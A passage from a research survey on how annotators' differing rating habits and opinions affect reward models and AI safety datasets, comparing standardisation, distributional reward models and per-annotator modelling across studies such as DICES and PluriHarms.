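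PEBS cannot detect such ratings. Someone who places the slider at random has an average of about 50 and a slope of about 0, and with enough data PEBS will estimate both accurately. The fitted line correctly predicts what that person will do next, but it doesn't represent any preference. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend asking people to rate the same items again in a later session and rewording items without changing their meaning. PRISM's accidental duplicates are too few and too close together in time for this.

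Stable ratings can still measure different things. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that both would pass a consistency test. The remedy would be a clearer question instead of a separate line for each rater.

### Reward models that keep different tastes

To serve someone like Dan, a reward model must be able to rank the answers differently for him. *P-GenRM*, by Zhang and colleagues (2026), partly achieves this by learning a set of typical users, called prototypes, and matching each person to them. For a person with few ratings, it can then draw on ratings from similar people rather than from the whole population. In Raj's comparison with whole conversations held out, P-GenRM reduced the error by 8.13%, against 5.88% for PEBS. P-GenRM needs extra computation each time someone uses the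 model, whereas PEBS only multiplies and adds.

That comparison covers predicted ratings, so it doesn't show how well either method picks the answer a person will prefer. According to Raj, a 2026 benchmark of individual preferences by Ma and colleagues found that the best reward models picked correctly 75.9% of the time. Fitting a rising line to those models' scores couldn't raise that figure, because it would leave the answers in the same order.

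*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) represents disagreement without tracking individuals. It trains several reward functions so that, for every pair of answers, the share of functions that score one answer higher matches the share of annotators who preferred it. If 70% of annotators prefer the first answer, seven out of ten equally weighted functions should score it higher. The method needs no annotator identifiers or predefined groups, so it could work with datasets that lack the identifiers PEBS requires.

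One of those functions could preserve Dan's reversed order, most of which PEBS would lose through shrinkage. But the set can't show which function is Dan's, and because the functions are learned only from pairs, they don't record that Cara found every answer unacceptable. PEBS would keep Cara's low level if she had rated enough answers.

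## Natural language inference: disagreement that remains after standardising

PRISM participants rarely rated the same answer, so Raj couldn't check whether the error left after correcting for each person's rating level was noise or a difference of opinion. Checking this requires many ratings of the same item, which researchers have collected for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

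Natural language inference datasets usually record one correct label per pair of sentences, often from a majority vote or an average. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested whether one label is enough by standardising each person's ratings and then checking whether disagreement remained.

### Fifty raters per pair

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski took 100 sentence pairs from each of five datasets and had 50 Mechanical Turk workers rate each pair. Workers assumed that the first sentence was true and moved a slider to show how likely the second one was. The slider ran from -50 (definitely false) to 50 (definitely true) but showed no numbers, and its centre meant that the second sentence might or might not be true. If the first sentence says that a woman is on a beach with her feet in the water, she is certainly outside, certainly not in her living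 room, and may or may not have brown hair.

The pairs came in batches of 20, and the 509 workers rated an average of about 50 pairs each. The researchers removed 14 workers whose ratings correlated unusually poorly with other people's. They also removed 37 people with fewer than 15 usable ratings, which they considered too few to estimate how someone uses the scale. This left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

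Pavlick and Kwiatkowski then z-scored each worker's ratings within each batch. Per-task z-scores caused problems in the translation contests because annotators' tasks contained different mixes of systems. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski avoid most of these problems by comparing only ratings of the same pair. If everyone who rated a pair saw it alongside the same 19 others, the mix of items can't explain their disagreement. Z-scores from different batches still aren't comparable.

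### Testing for two clusters

An average near zero can mean that everyone considers the second sentence uncertain, or that half the raters think it true and half think it false. To tell these cases apart, the researchers set aside ten ratings of each pair and fitted two models to the rest, 29 ratings on average. One model was a single normal distribution. The other was a mixture,

$$p(z) = \sum_k w_k\,N(z;\,m_k,\,s_k^2),$$

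where cluster $k$ has mean $m_k$, standard deviation $s_k$ and a share $w_k$ of the ratings. The fitting procedure chose the number of clusters and could settle on one. The researchers then checked which model made the ten held-out ratings more probable. Extra clusters can always improve the fit to the ratings used for fitting, but if they reflect accidents of the sample, they make the predictions worse.

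Suppose half the raters' z-scores for an item are around -1 and half are around 1, with a standard deviation of 0.3 within each half. The best-fitting single normal distribution peaks at 0, where there are almost no ratings. A mixture of two normal distributions, one for each half, would typically make ten new ratings about 250 times more probable than the single distribution would.

Most pairs had a single cluster. In 20% of pairs, the mixture included a second cluster with more than a fifth of the weight, but it rarely included a sizeable third. When the mixture used extra clusters, it usually predicted the held-out ratings better than the single distribution and very rarely predicted them worse. In one pair, people disagreed about whether swatting something is necessarily forceful, and in another, about whether a confession has to be true.

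Pavlick and Kwiatkowski conclude that many disagreements persist as the number of raters grows. Their evidence is that clusters found in one set of ratings reappeared in the held-out set, but they didn't report how the share of split pairs changed with the number of raters. Small panels would miss many splits. If 30% of people hold a minority view, three randomly chosen raters will all come from the majority about a third of the time.

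More context didn't produce agreement either. In a second experiment, the researchers replaced one word in a Wikipedia sentence with a related word and asked raters whether the new sentence followed from the old one. Raters saw either the two words alone, the two sentences, or the new sentence with the whole original paragraph.

| Context | Variance of z-scores for the same pair | Mixture's average advantage (log-likelihood) |
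|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Sentences | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Paragraph | 0.56 | 0.22 |

For instance, raters broadly agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking. After reading a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, some of them decided that it didn't involve picnicking.

The rising variance is weak evidence of greater disagreement, partly because the ratings are z-scored. Suppose raters always scatter by 10 points around a pair's average. If the averages of the pairs in a batch have a standard deviation of 20 points, the scatter makes up 20% of each rater's variance. If that standard deviation is only 10, it makes up 50%. Z-scoring fixes each rater's total variance at 1, so the variance within pairs would rise from 0.2 to 0.5 without any change in disagreement. Longer texts are also more tiring to judge, which may add random errors. The mixture's advantage is better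 evidence, because rescaling all the ratings doesn't change it and random errors shouldn't form separate clusters. The advantage rose from words to sentences, but the small further rise with paragraphs wasn't significant.

### Which disagreement survives standardising

Differences in scale use can also create two clusters. Suppose ten raters place every pair 20 points higher than ten others do. The raw ratings of each pair then form two clusters, even though all twenty people rank the pairs identically. Z-scoring merges the clusters, leaving only differences due to noise and to each rater's view of that particular pair. Noise usually produces a single cluster, so a second one that remains after standardising suggests that people interpreted the pair differently. Standardising can therefore help researchers find disagreement, provided they examine the distribution of the z-scores before averaging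 them.

It finds only disagreement that is specific to some of the items. Suppose two groups of raters agree about most of a batch, but one group rates the disputed pairs 40 points higher. Centring subtracts each group's own average, with these results:

| Disputed pairs in a batch of 20 | Gap left on disputed pairs | Gap created on the other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | -2 |
| 10 | 20 | -20 |
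| 20 | 0 | – |

If the groups disagree about only one pair in the batch, standardising leaves that disagreement almost unchanged. If they disagree about half the batch, standardising halves the difference on those pairs and creates a false difference of the same size on the pairs they had agreed about. If they differ by the same amount on every pair, which is level disagreement, standardising removes the difference entirely.

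Specialists in natural language inference have argued about what should count as an inference. Some want precise rules, while others want to accept whatever an ordinary reader would conclude. A strict rater might put every merely likely conclusion near the centre of the slider. If a batch consisted mostly of such conclusions, z-scoring would remove most of the difference between that rater and a relaxed one.

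Some of the remaining clusters may come from how raters use the scale. A few WMT annotators treated their slider as a short list of options. If some raters here did the same, they might push the slider to the end for "probably true" while others stopped halfway. Z-scoring can't align these two habits, so raters who share an opinion could still form two clusters. A mixture model may also fit two normal distributions to one lopsided group, such as ratings piled up at the end of the slider with a long tail.

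Real and lasting disagreement can also come from a common mistake. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) describes an annotation task on sentences such as "she began the book", where the reader has to supply an activity like reading or writing. Annotators disagreed because some found it hard to imagine a different scenario. Typically only one label was correct, so treating both answers as equally valid would have been wrong.

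### Asking annotators for their reasons

An annotator's written explanation for a low score may show whether the score reflects strictness or a serious fault in the answer. *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments* (Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used such explanations to put different people's ratings on a common scale. Eight crowd workers judged answers to questions about news articles, with five workers per answer. Each worker labelled an answer as complete or as missing minor, major or all relevant information, then explained the choice and listed the sentences the answer should have covered.

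The workers' standards clearly varied. Among answers from one language model, one worker called 69% complete, while two others called 43% and 48% complete.

Wadhwa and colleagues gave GPT-4 the article, the worker's label and explanation, the list of missing sentences, and a rubric for scoring out of 100. Under the rubric, GPT-4 deducted 5 to 30 points for missing minor details and at least 40 for missing a major part. They wrote the rubric after reading 20 annotations, so researchers could add distinctions to the scale without asking anyone to rate again.

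One question asked why inflation was expected to remain high. Four workers said the answer lacked major information, and GPT-4 scored their judgments 30, 40, 40 and 50, depending on what they said was wrong or missing. The fifth called the answer comprehensive but noted that it broke off before the end, and GPT-4 scored that judgment 80. Unlike z-scoring, this method can give different scores to the same label from the same person.

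To test it, three experts applied the rubric to 145 judgments. The table shows how far each method's scores were from the experts' average, in points.

| Method | All labels | Missing minor | Missing major |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed score for each label (100, 70, 30, 0) | 10.1 | 15.1 | 12.8 |
| GPT-4's average score for each label | 8.4 | 8.7 | 14.1 |
| GPT-4's score for each explanation | 8.1 | 7.9 | 14.4 |
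| GPT-4's score without the rubric | 12.9 | 15.6 | 19.8 |

Wadhwa and colleagues emphasise that their method had the lowest overall error, but using GPT-4's average score for each label was almost as good. Most of the improvement over the fixed scores therefore came from better spacing between the labels. Using the individual explanations reduced the error on minor omissions but not on major ones, where the experts often differed by 13 to 22 points. The experts read the same explanations as GPT-4, so comparing their scores with GPT-4's tests how well it applied the rubric, not whether the new scores measure the answers better.

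Agreement between workers hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.33 for the original labels and 0.32 for the new scores. Wadhwa and colleagues present this as a success, because they wanted a finer scale that preserved real disagreement. But rank correlation ignores offsets, so it wouldn't show whether the method had removed any. The method also left every "complete" at 100 and every "missing all" at 0. Those two labels made up 85% of all judgments, so only 15% could change. A worker who called answers complete too readily was just as lenient after the correction.

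The results also depend on one model, a June 2023 version of GPT-4, because Wadhwa and colleagues didn't try another. Four repeated runs gave errors between 7.97 and 8.18 points, which rules out large random variation, but GPT-4 could still have a consistent bias in how it interprets certain writing styles. Some explanations contained little for any model to use. One worker wrote only that some more detail could have been included, which GPT-4 scored at 75 and the experts at 63.

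Explanations are also expensive. Workers earned $2 before bonuses for an article with four or five questions, whereas Pavlick and Kwiatkowski had paid 30 cents for 20 slider ratings. Reading an article takes longer than reading two sentences, so writing reasons accounts for only part of the difference, but asking for them on every item in a large reward-model dataset would still be expensive. Developers could instead ask for reasons only from annotators with unusual averages and on items where the standardised ratings split.

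### Why people split over chatbot answers

The same kind of item-specific disagreement is common in reward-model data. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied individual judgments from two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, including the disputed items that HelpSteer2's creators had filtered out. They counted a pair as split if annotators disagreed about which answer was better, unless no one had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were split. For HelpSteer2, they derived each preference from one annotator's ratings of both answers, so leniency can't explain the splits in that dataset.

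Three of the researchers read 50 split pairs from each dataset and recorded likely causes, often more than one per pair.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Request with several reasonable readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Choice between two refusals | 20% | 0% |
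| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most splits come from individual preferences, and the table supports this. But they inferred the causes from the texts without asking the annotators, and they agreed only moderately with each other when classifying the causes (kappa was just under 0.6). When a split comes from an error, such as one annotator missing a false statement that another noticed, the developer should find out who was right instead of preserving both judgments.

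Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models on these data and found that the models usually favoured one answer strongly even when annotators disagreed. A regression model trained on combined HelpSteer2 ratings scored the two answers 1.57 points apart on average when annotators agreed on the better one, and 1.34 points apart when they had strong preferences in opposite directions. A chatbot trained on such rewards would learn one side's preference almost as firmly as a preference that annotators shared.

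Training on every annotator's judgment instead of the combined label made the predicted gaps smaller, but they still weren't a useful sign of disagreement. The researchers measured this with AUROC, which here is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen split pair as more disputed than a randomly chosen agreed pair. The standard reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

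A single score can't fully represent the difference between a tie and a split. A Bradley-Terry model should give two answers the same reward whether all annotators find them equally good or half strongly prefer one and half strongly prefer the other.

### Reward models that predict the spread

A distributional reward model predicts a range of possible scores for an answer instead of one number. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) lists three kinds: models that predict a mean and a variance, models that predict a probability for each rating category, and ensembles of several reward models.

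Zhang and colleagues tried the first two. Their mean-variance model gives answer $A$ a mean reward $\mu_A$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_A$. For two answers, the difference in reward has the distribution

$$r_A-r_B \sim N\!\left(\mu_A-\mu_B,\ \sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\sigma_A\sigma_B\right),$$

where $\rho$ allows for people judging similar answers alike. A difference between -0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one of up to 1.5 in either direction as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong preference. Training adjusts the means and variances until the predicted shares match the annotators' choices.

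Suppose two answers have equal means. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.4, the model predicts that 79% of people will call it a tie and almost nobody will have a strong preference. With a standard deviation of 2, it predicts 20% ties and about 23% with a strong preference in each direction. A Bradley-Terry model would give each answer a probability of one half of being preferred in both cases.

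| Model | Accuracy, MultiPref | AUROC, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, combined labels | 66.3% | 0.46 | 68.3% | 0.48 |
| Mean and variance | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
| Probability of each rating | – | – | 65.9% | 0.65 |

The mean-variance model detected splits better without losing accuracy. An AUROC of 0.65 is still modest, because the model ranks a split pair above an agreed one only about two times in three. But the model can help developers choose what to inspect. Zhang and colleagues used the model in the last row to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model scores chatbots' answers. In 21 of them, the dispute was over whether to comply or refuse, and WildBench's automatic judge always gave the higher score to the answer that complied.

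The model in the last row learns from raw ratings, so it can also treat differences in scale use as disagreement. If harsh annotators gave every answer a 2 and lenient ones gave every answer a 4, it would learn to predict disagreement on every answer. Standardising each annotator's ratings first, as Pavlick and Kwiatkowski did, would prevent this, but it requires annotator identifiers, which HelpSteer2 lacks. It would also remove from the predicted spread any real disagreement about how good the answers are overall.

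Comparisons create a different difficulty. Consider a mean-variance model trained only on which answer people preferred, with $\rho$ set to zero. It predicts

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the data can't determine how large the spread is. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* uses coarse quality labels to fix the solution. Zhang and colleagues' fixed boundaries for ties and strong preferences also set a scale.

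A large variance still doesn't show whether opinions are spread evenly or form two camps. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) presents a model that can predict a distribution of scores with several peaks. On HelpSteer2 answers with repeated ratings, its predictions matched the distribution of human scores better than single numbers or simple global distributions did, and it predicted several peaks more often where people disagreed more. This is the closest counterpart in reward modelling to Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's mixtures, but HelpSteer2's three to five ratings per answer are far too few to establish two clusters for any one answer.

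A simpler approach keeps one score per answer and changes how far apart training pushes the scores. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, add a margin to the Bradley-Terry loss, as Wang and colleagues did, but base it on estimated agreement instead of one annotator's strength of preference. If $k$ of $n$ judges prefer the first answer, the margin is

$$m = \frac{|k-n/2|}{n/2}.$$

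A unanimous vote of ten gives a margin of 1, an eight-to-two vote gives 0.6, and an even split gives 0. A margin of 0 removes the extra push but leaves the ordinary loss, so training on an evenly split pair still pushes the rewards apart in the direction of its single recorded label.

Padmakumar and colleagues had no repeated human judgments for their training data, so they asked Llama 3 70B to judge each pair ten times. They compared the resulting reward model with three people's estimates of how many out of ten users would prefer each answer. On 106 prompts with several acceptable answers, the correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.63, while on 44 with one correct answer it stayed at 0.80. The gain appeared where it would be expected, but it's small for a test of this size. Ten samples from one language model also reflect how much that model's judgments vary, which may differ from how much people's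 do.

The image reward model *Z-Reward* also predicts a distribution over scores from 1 to 5. Most of its training images have one human score, so they don't show how much annotators differ. A large teacher model reasons about an image and assigns a probability to each score. Training rewards it for putting the average of that distribution close to the human score, and also matches the difference between two images' scores to the difference that annotators gave. A smaller student model then learns to reproduce the teacher's distribution without writing out the reasoning. The distribution therefore shows the teacher's uncertainty between neighbouring scores, and the paper describes it as a prediction rather than an observed distribution of annotators' opinions.

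Predicting a distribution still has a practical benefit, because it keeps averages of 3.8 and 4.2 distinct, whereas a model that outputs a whole number would give both images a 4. The smaller model agreed with human preferences on 88.6% of test pairs. But the developers drop the highest and lowest human scores for each test image before combining the rest. If four annotators give an image a 5 and one gives it a 1, the remaining scores are all 5s and the image looks undisputed. The dropped 1 might be a slip, a harsh annotator's usual score, or the only report of a serious flaw.

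## Safety and harm ratings: when a rater's average is itself a judgment

Standardising the sentence-pair ratings preserved disagreement about particular items but removed differences in raters' general strictness. Losing those differences matters more when people rate how harmful AI conversations or requests are, because a developer has to decide which requests a chatbot should refuse, and strict and relaxed raters would disagree about which ones. Two datasets show how much raters differ in strictness. Everyone in each dataset judged the same items, so the differences can't come from the mix of items.

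### The same 350 conversations

For *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues collected safety judgments of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. In the larger part of the dataset, 173 raters in the United States and India each judged a subset of 990 conversations, so each rater's average depends on which conversations they were given. In the smaller part, DICES-350, 123 American raters each judged all 350 conversations. The researchers removed 19 for poor work, leaving 104, with similar numbers of Asian, Black, Latine and White raters.

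These raters answered 16 questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy with "yes", "no" or "unsure" instead of numbers. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, their overall label for the conversation was "unsafe". About 33% of the overall labels were "unsafe", just over 60% were "safe" and the rest were "unsure".

The rule magnifies small differences in how readily raters answer "yes". Suppose one rater wrongly answers "yes" to 1% of questions and another to 3%, independently of the content. Over 16 questions, the first would label 15% of harmless conversations unsafe and the second 39%.

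Z-scores don't apply directly to such labels, and coding them as numbers has odd effects. If a rater labels a share $p$ of conversations unsafe, and the analyst codes unsafe as 1 and everything else as 0, then

$$z(\text{unsafe}) = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad z(\text{not unsafe}) = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}.$$

Standardising per annotator turns an "unsafe" label into 3 for a rater who uses it 10% of the time, and into 1 for a rater who uses it half the time. Giving the first rater's label three times the weight is sensible if the second rater applies the label too readily, but not if the first overlooks harms.

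DICES-350 also has a label from a trust and safety expert for every conversation. The expert label and the crowd's majority label differed in 34% of conversations. The expert chose unsafe and the crowd safe in 30%, while the reverse was true in only 4%. This imbalance looks like level disagreement, though the majority rule contributes to it, because a conversation that 40% of raters consider unsafe still gets a crowd label of safe.

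### Differences between groups

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, analysed both parts of DICES. Their main example is a conversation in which a person proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replied cheerfully. Of the 104 raters, 61 called it unsafe and 35 called it safe. The share who called it unsafe was 36% among White raters (about 9 of 25) and 70% among Black raters (about 16 of 23). The researchers suggest that the history of racial violence against Black Americans explains the gap. They picked the example to illustrate disagreement, so it doesn't show how common such gaps are.

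Across all the conversations, race alone had no clear effect on the ratings once the researchers had accounted for the other characteristics, but race combined with gender did. In the model's estimates, East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters of either gender to report a problem.

The lynching example seems to involve a difference over particular content, because a general habit of ticking "yes" would have raised Black raters' figures everywhere. Standardising would leave most of this gap in place, as it did with disagreement about single sentence pairs.

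Homan and colleagues also let their model vary how strongly each rater responded to the severity that experts had assigned to a conversation. This improved the model's predictive fit, but the share of variance it explained rose only from 55.0% to 55.2%. Raters therefore seem to differ in spread as well as level, but the effect is small.

The data may understate disagreement, because one reason the researchers flagged people for removal was that they disagreed unusually often with other raters. They inspected each person's answers before excluding anyone, which reduces the risk of losing a careful rater with a minority view.

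### A hundred people and 150 prompts

*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) had 100 Americans each rate the same 150 prompts, in random order, from 0 to 100. The instructions asked them to imagine that an AI assistant gave a helpful and accurate answer to each prompt, and to rate how harmful that would be. The instructions also fixed both ends of the scale with examples, placing a question about the weather in Seattle at 0 and a question about trafficking children across borders at 100. Participants placed everything else according to their own values.

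The researchers had a language model write 62,612 prompts at 11 intended levels of harm, then selected 150 that were mostly borderline, with nearly two thirds from the three middle levels. Raters disagreed most in the middle to upper part of the range, where a developer would have the most trouble deciding what to refuse.

Participants who reported more experience of online toxicity, or who used social media more, gave higher harm ratings. Men, more educated people and more liberal people gave lower ones. Together, these and the other traits explained only 2.3% of the variance in the ratings, or 6.9% when the model included combinations of traits. Features of the prompts explained 27.3%.

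Rater traits explain 2.3% of the variance in ratings, but most of that variance lies between prompts, where no rater trait can explain it. If differences in raters' average strictness (their offsets) made up 15% of the variance, for instance, traits would account for about a sixth of those differences. Most of the variation in strictness would still be unexplained.

Li and colleagues standardised the harm ratings, apparently with one mean and one standard deviation for the whole dataset, which keeps every difference between participants. Per-annotator z-scoring would have erased the finding about traits, because it would have made every participant's average zero.

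In the same study, the researchers did centre each participant's answers to a survey about personal values. Centring makes more sense there because the aim was to learn how much each value mattered to a person relative to their other values. Someone who rates all ten values as very important reveals little about their priorities.

### Where refusal should begin

Suppose two groups rate ten prompts for harm from 0 to 100, and both understand 50 as the point at which a chatbot should refuse. Both groups rank the prompts in the same order, but the stricter group rates them 24 points higher.

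| Prompt | Relaxed group | Strict group | Z-score, either group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 28 | -1.57 |
| 2 | 10 | 34 | -1.22 |
| 3 | 16 | 40 | -0.87 |
| 4 | 22 | 46 | -0.52 |
| 5 | 28 | 52 | -0.17 |
| 6 | 34 | 58 | 0.17 |
| 7 | 40 | 64 | 0.52 |
| 8 | 46 | 70 | 0.87 |
| 9 | 52 | 76 | 1.22 |
| 10 | 58 | 82 | 1.57 |

The relaxed group finds two prompts unacceptable and the strict group finds six. They disagree only on prompts 5 to 8, but because their z-scores are identical, a model trained on the z-scores can't learn about that disagreement. The refusal line of 50 corresponds to a z-score of 1.10 for the relaxed group and -0.29 for the strict one, and neither value can be worked out from the standardised data alone.

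A developer might choose zero as the cut-off because it looks natural. The chatbot would then refuse five prompts, an outcome neither group wanted. The zero also depends on which prompts the researchers happened to collect. If they added ten harmless questions that both groups rated 0, the relaxed group's average would fall from 31 to 15.5 and the strict group's from 55 to 27.5. With their ratings unchanged, eight of the original prompts would now be above average for the relaxed group and all ten for the strict group.

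Keeping the raw ratings preserves the disagreement but doesn't settle it. If the two groups are equally large, four prompts average above 50. If 80% of the raters are relaxed, three do. What the chatbot refuses then depends on the make-up of the panel, even if nobody chose it with that in mind. PluriHarms also asked raters how harmful a prompt was, not whether an assistant should refuse it, so even its raw ratings don't establish that refusal should begin at 50.

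| Use of the ratings | After per-annotator z-scoring |
|---|---|
| Rank several answers to one prompt | Still works |
| Choose the least harmful of several answers | Still works |
| Refuse everything above a fixed level of harm | Fails: the level is gone |
| Report how harmful a chatbot's answers are | Fails: only relative harm remains |
| Compare the strictness of two groups | Fails: on shared items, every average is zero |

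Rankings can recover the refusal line if one of the answers to each prompt is a refusal. Raters who find the request unacceptable will put the refusal first, and others will put a helpful answer first, so the two groups' rankings would differ on prompts 5 to 8. Their disagreement about prompts, which had appeared in the level of their ratings, would now appear in the order of the answers, which z-scoring preserves. This works only if raters judge the refusal on the same scale as the other answers, and some will prefer a refusal for its polite wording or dislike it for lecturing.

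### Is a high average a habit or an opinion?

Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, describe a rating as the product of two steps. Item $i$ has an underlying severity $V_i$, which rater $j$ perceives as $f_j(V_i)$. The rater then turns that perception into a score $S_{ij}$, with

$$P(S_{ij} \ge k) = M_{jk}\big(f_j(V_i)\big).$$

The function $f_j$ represents the rater's opinion, and $M_{jk}$ represents the rater's habits in using the scale. We can observe only the combination of the two in the ratings, as with the two parts of an offset.

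Survey research gives reasons to suspect that habit affects how people use a rating scale. Some people prefer the ends of the scale (extreme responding), and some tend to agree regardless of the statement (acquiescent responding). Comparisons between countries have often found differences in both habits, so a gap between two countries' average harm ratings need not reflect a difference in values. Critics reply that researchers often infer these habits from the same answers they are trying to interpret. People with stronger opinions also use the ends of the scale more, so correcting for extreme responding can erase a real difference in opinion.

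Extreme responding is also a habit that shifting and rescaling a rater's scores can't correct. Mishra and colleagues warn that such habits can affect a model through its training and make it refuse harmless requests.

They tested how well raters from different groups used a scale from 0 to 4 for the harmfulness of AI-generated images. Let $P(s)$ be the share of images scored $s$ that trained experts labelled unsafe. If a higher score means greater severity, $P(s)$ should rise at every step, and the researchers measure this with

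$$\frac16\sum_{s=1}^{4}\sum_{i=0}^{s-1}\Big[P(s)-\max_{j\le i}P(j)\Big].$$

Suppose the five shares are 5%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 85% for one group and 5%, 40%, 40%, 40% and 85% for another. A 4 from either group is a serious warning, but the second group's 1s, 2s and 3s are interchangeable. The measure is 0.67 for the first group and 0.53 for the second.

Latinx and East Asian groups had the lowest values when experts supplied the reference, although they separated safe from unsafe images about as well as other groups did. When the other crowd raters supplied it instead, Black groups had the lowest values and also separated the images least well. Raters who use the scale carelessly should score low against either reference, so habit alone is a poor explanation for the change. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the crowd's collective judgment may miss harms that historically marginalised groups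 perceive and that the experts' guidelines cover. They acknowledge that no such measure can explain why groups differ, and recommend talking to raters as well.

The view that offsets reflect values and should count therefore has some support, but this comes mostly from differences over particular content and is weaker for a person's overall average. The link between toxicity experience and high ratings in PluriHarms could mean that people who have suffered abuse recognise harm better, or that they are quicker to pick a high number. Either way, the traits that Li and colleagues measured leave most of the variation unexplained.

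### Modelling each annotator

A third position is that offsets contain both habit and opinion, so developers should model each annotator instead of correcting the ratings. Aroyo and colleagues describe a 2022 method by Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran that predicts every rater's label separately while sharing most of the network between them, and that improved performance on subjective tasks such as detecting hate speech. In its simplest form, such a model might predict that rater $j$ calls text $x$ harmful with probability

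$$\sigma\big(w_j \cdot h(x) + b_j\big),$$

where $h(x)$ is the shared description of the text. The number $b_j$ represents the rater's general strictness, and the weights $w_j$ let the rater care more than others about, say, sexual content than violence. The model keeps both without having to say where they come from.

Li and colleagues used PluriHarms to test how much individual modelling helps. They gave GPT-4.1 ratings of 100 prompts and asked it to predict a participant's ratings of the other 50. Its mean error was 25.4 points when it was given the average ratings and 19.6 points when it was given the participant's own. PEBS, the shrinkage method used on PRISM, also improved predictions for these participants.

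When GPT-4.1 received a written summary of the participant's values instead of their ratings, the error was 23.3 points. Li and colleagues conclude that such summaries miss part of what drives people's judgments. Another explanation is that GPT-4.1 could see from the ratings how high or low a person tends to score, which a list of beliefs doesn't include. Comparing both methods with a baseline that always predicts the participant's average rating would show how much of the gain from using ratings came from knowing that average alone.

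A developer still has to choose how to turn a hundred predictions into one decision. Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes that choice explicit. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes jury learning as a method that models every annotator and lets the developer specify which people or groups should decide, and in what proportions.

Here are the results for the ten prompts with juries of twelve.

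| Strict jurors | Prompts refused if the average rating exceeds 50 | Prompts refused by majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 9 | 5 | 6 |
| 12 | 6 | 6 |

Averaging the jurors' ratings adds one refusal for every three strict jurors, whereas under voting the number of refusals jumps from two to six once strict jurors have a majority. Had the developer z-scored the ratings first, every jury would have behaved the same way, and choosing its members would have been pointless. But unstandardised ratings also reflect how people use the scale, so someone who gives high numbers without holding stricter views counts as a strict juror.

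### What the annotators are there to do

Whether that is a fault depends on why the developer consults these annotators. Coyne distinguishes three roles they can play: extending the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for, providing evidence about some fact, or exercising authority as representatives of the public. Coyne doesn't discuss standardising, but each role has a consequence for it.

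If annotators are meant to apply the designers' judgment, an annotator's offset is an error even when it expresses a sincere opinion. Coyne's example is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model whose designers wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences and favoured annotators who agreed with them. Z-scoring is harmless here if the designers then set the refusal threshold themselves. A better correction would compare each annotator's ratings with the designers' ratings of the same items, because the average annotator may be more lenient than the designers.

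When annotators provide evidence about an objective matter, such as whether a medication dose is dangerous, a rater's offset from the group's average resembles the bias of a faulty instrument. There is a strong case for correcting it, but Coyne notes that sometimes only people in a certain position can foresee how something will harm them. Their higher ratings may then be more accurate, in which case pulling them towards the average would make the evidence worse.

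If the ratings are instead meant to measure what a community finds offensive, they need to capture the distribution of opinions, and z-scoring removes part of it. Coyne considers agreement between annotators a poor test of quality here, because annotators from a divided community should disagree. On that view, higher agreement after standardising would not show that the ratings had improved.

On the authority model, a person's verdict counts because of who they are, and adjusting it without their consent is like editing a ballot. But the authority belongs to the verdict, not the number, so if a representative writes 70 and means "acceptable", treating the 70 as a vote to refuse also misrepresents them. The remedy is to ask for the verdict directly, as one of Coyne's sample questions does by asking whether the system should be unable to produce the output.

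Neither dataset would meet Coyne's conditions for authority: the annotators must be a random or representative group, and the designers must have agreed to be bound by it. DICES-350 balanced its groups so that researchers could compare them, rather than matching them to their shares of the population, and PluriHarms accepted qualified volunteers first come, first served.

Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate questions and giving raters a suitable role in each. DICES shows why one correction per person may be too crude. Whether a claim is misinformation is largely a factual question, while political controversies are Coyne's main case for treating raters as authorities. It might be right to correct a rater's leniency about misinformation but preserve it on political topics, but the overall safe-or-unsafe label combines the two.

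### Tests that could separate the two

Survey researchers use anchoring vignettes to detect differences in how people use a rating scale. Respondents answer the question of interest and also rate short descriptions of fixed cases. The analyst then interprets each answer relative to the same person's ratings of the cases. Suppose three people rate a mild case, a serious case and a disputed prompt.

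| Rater | Mild case | Serious case | Disputed prompt | Position of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
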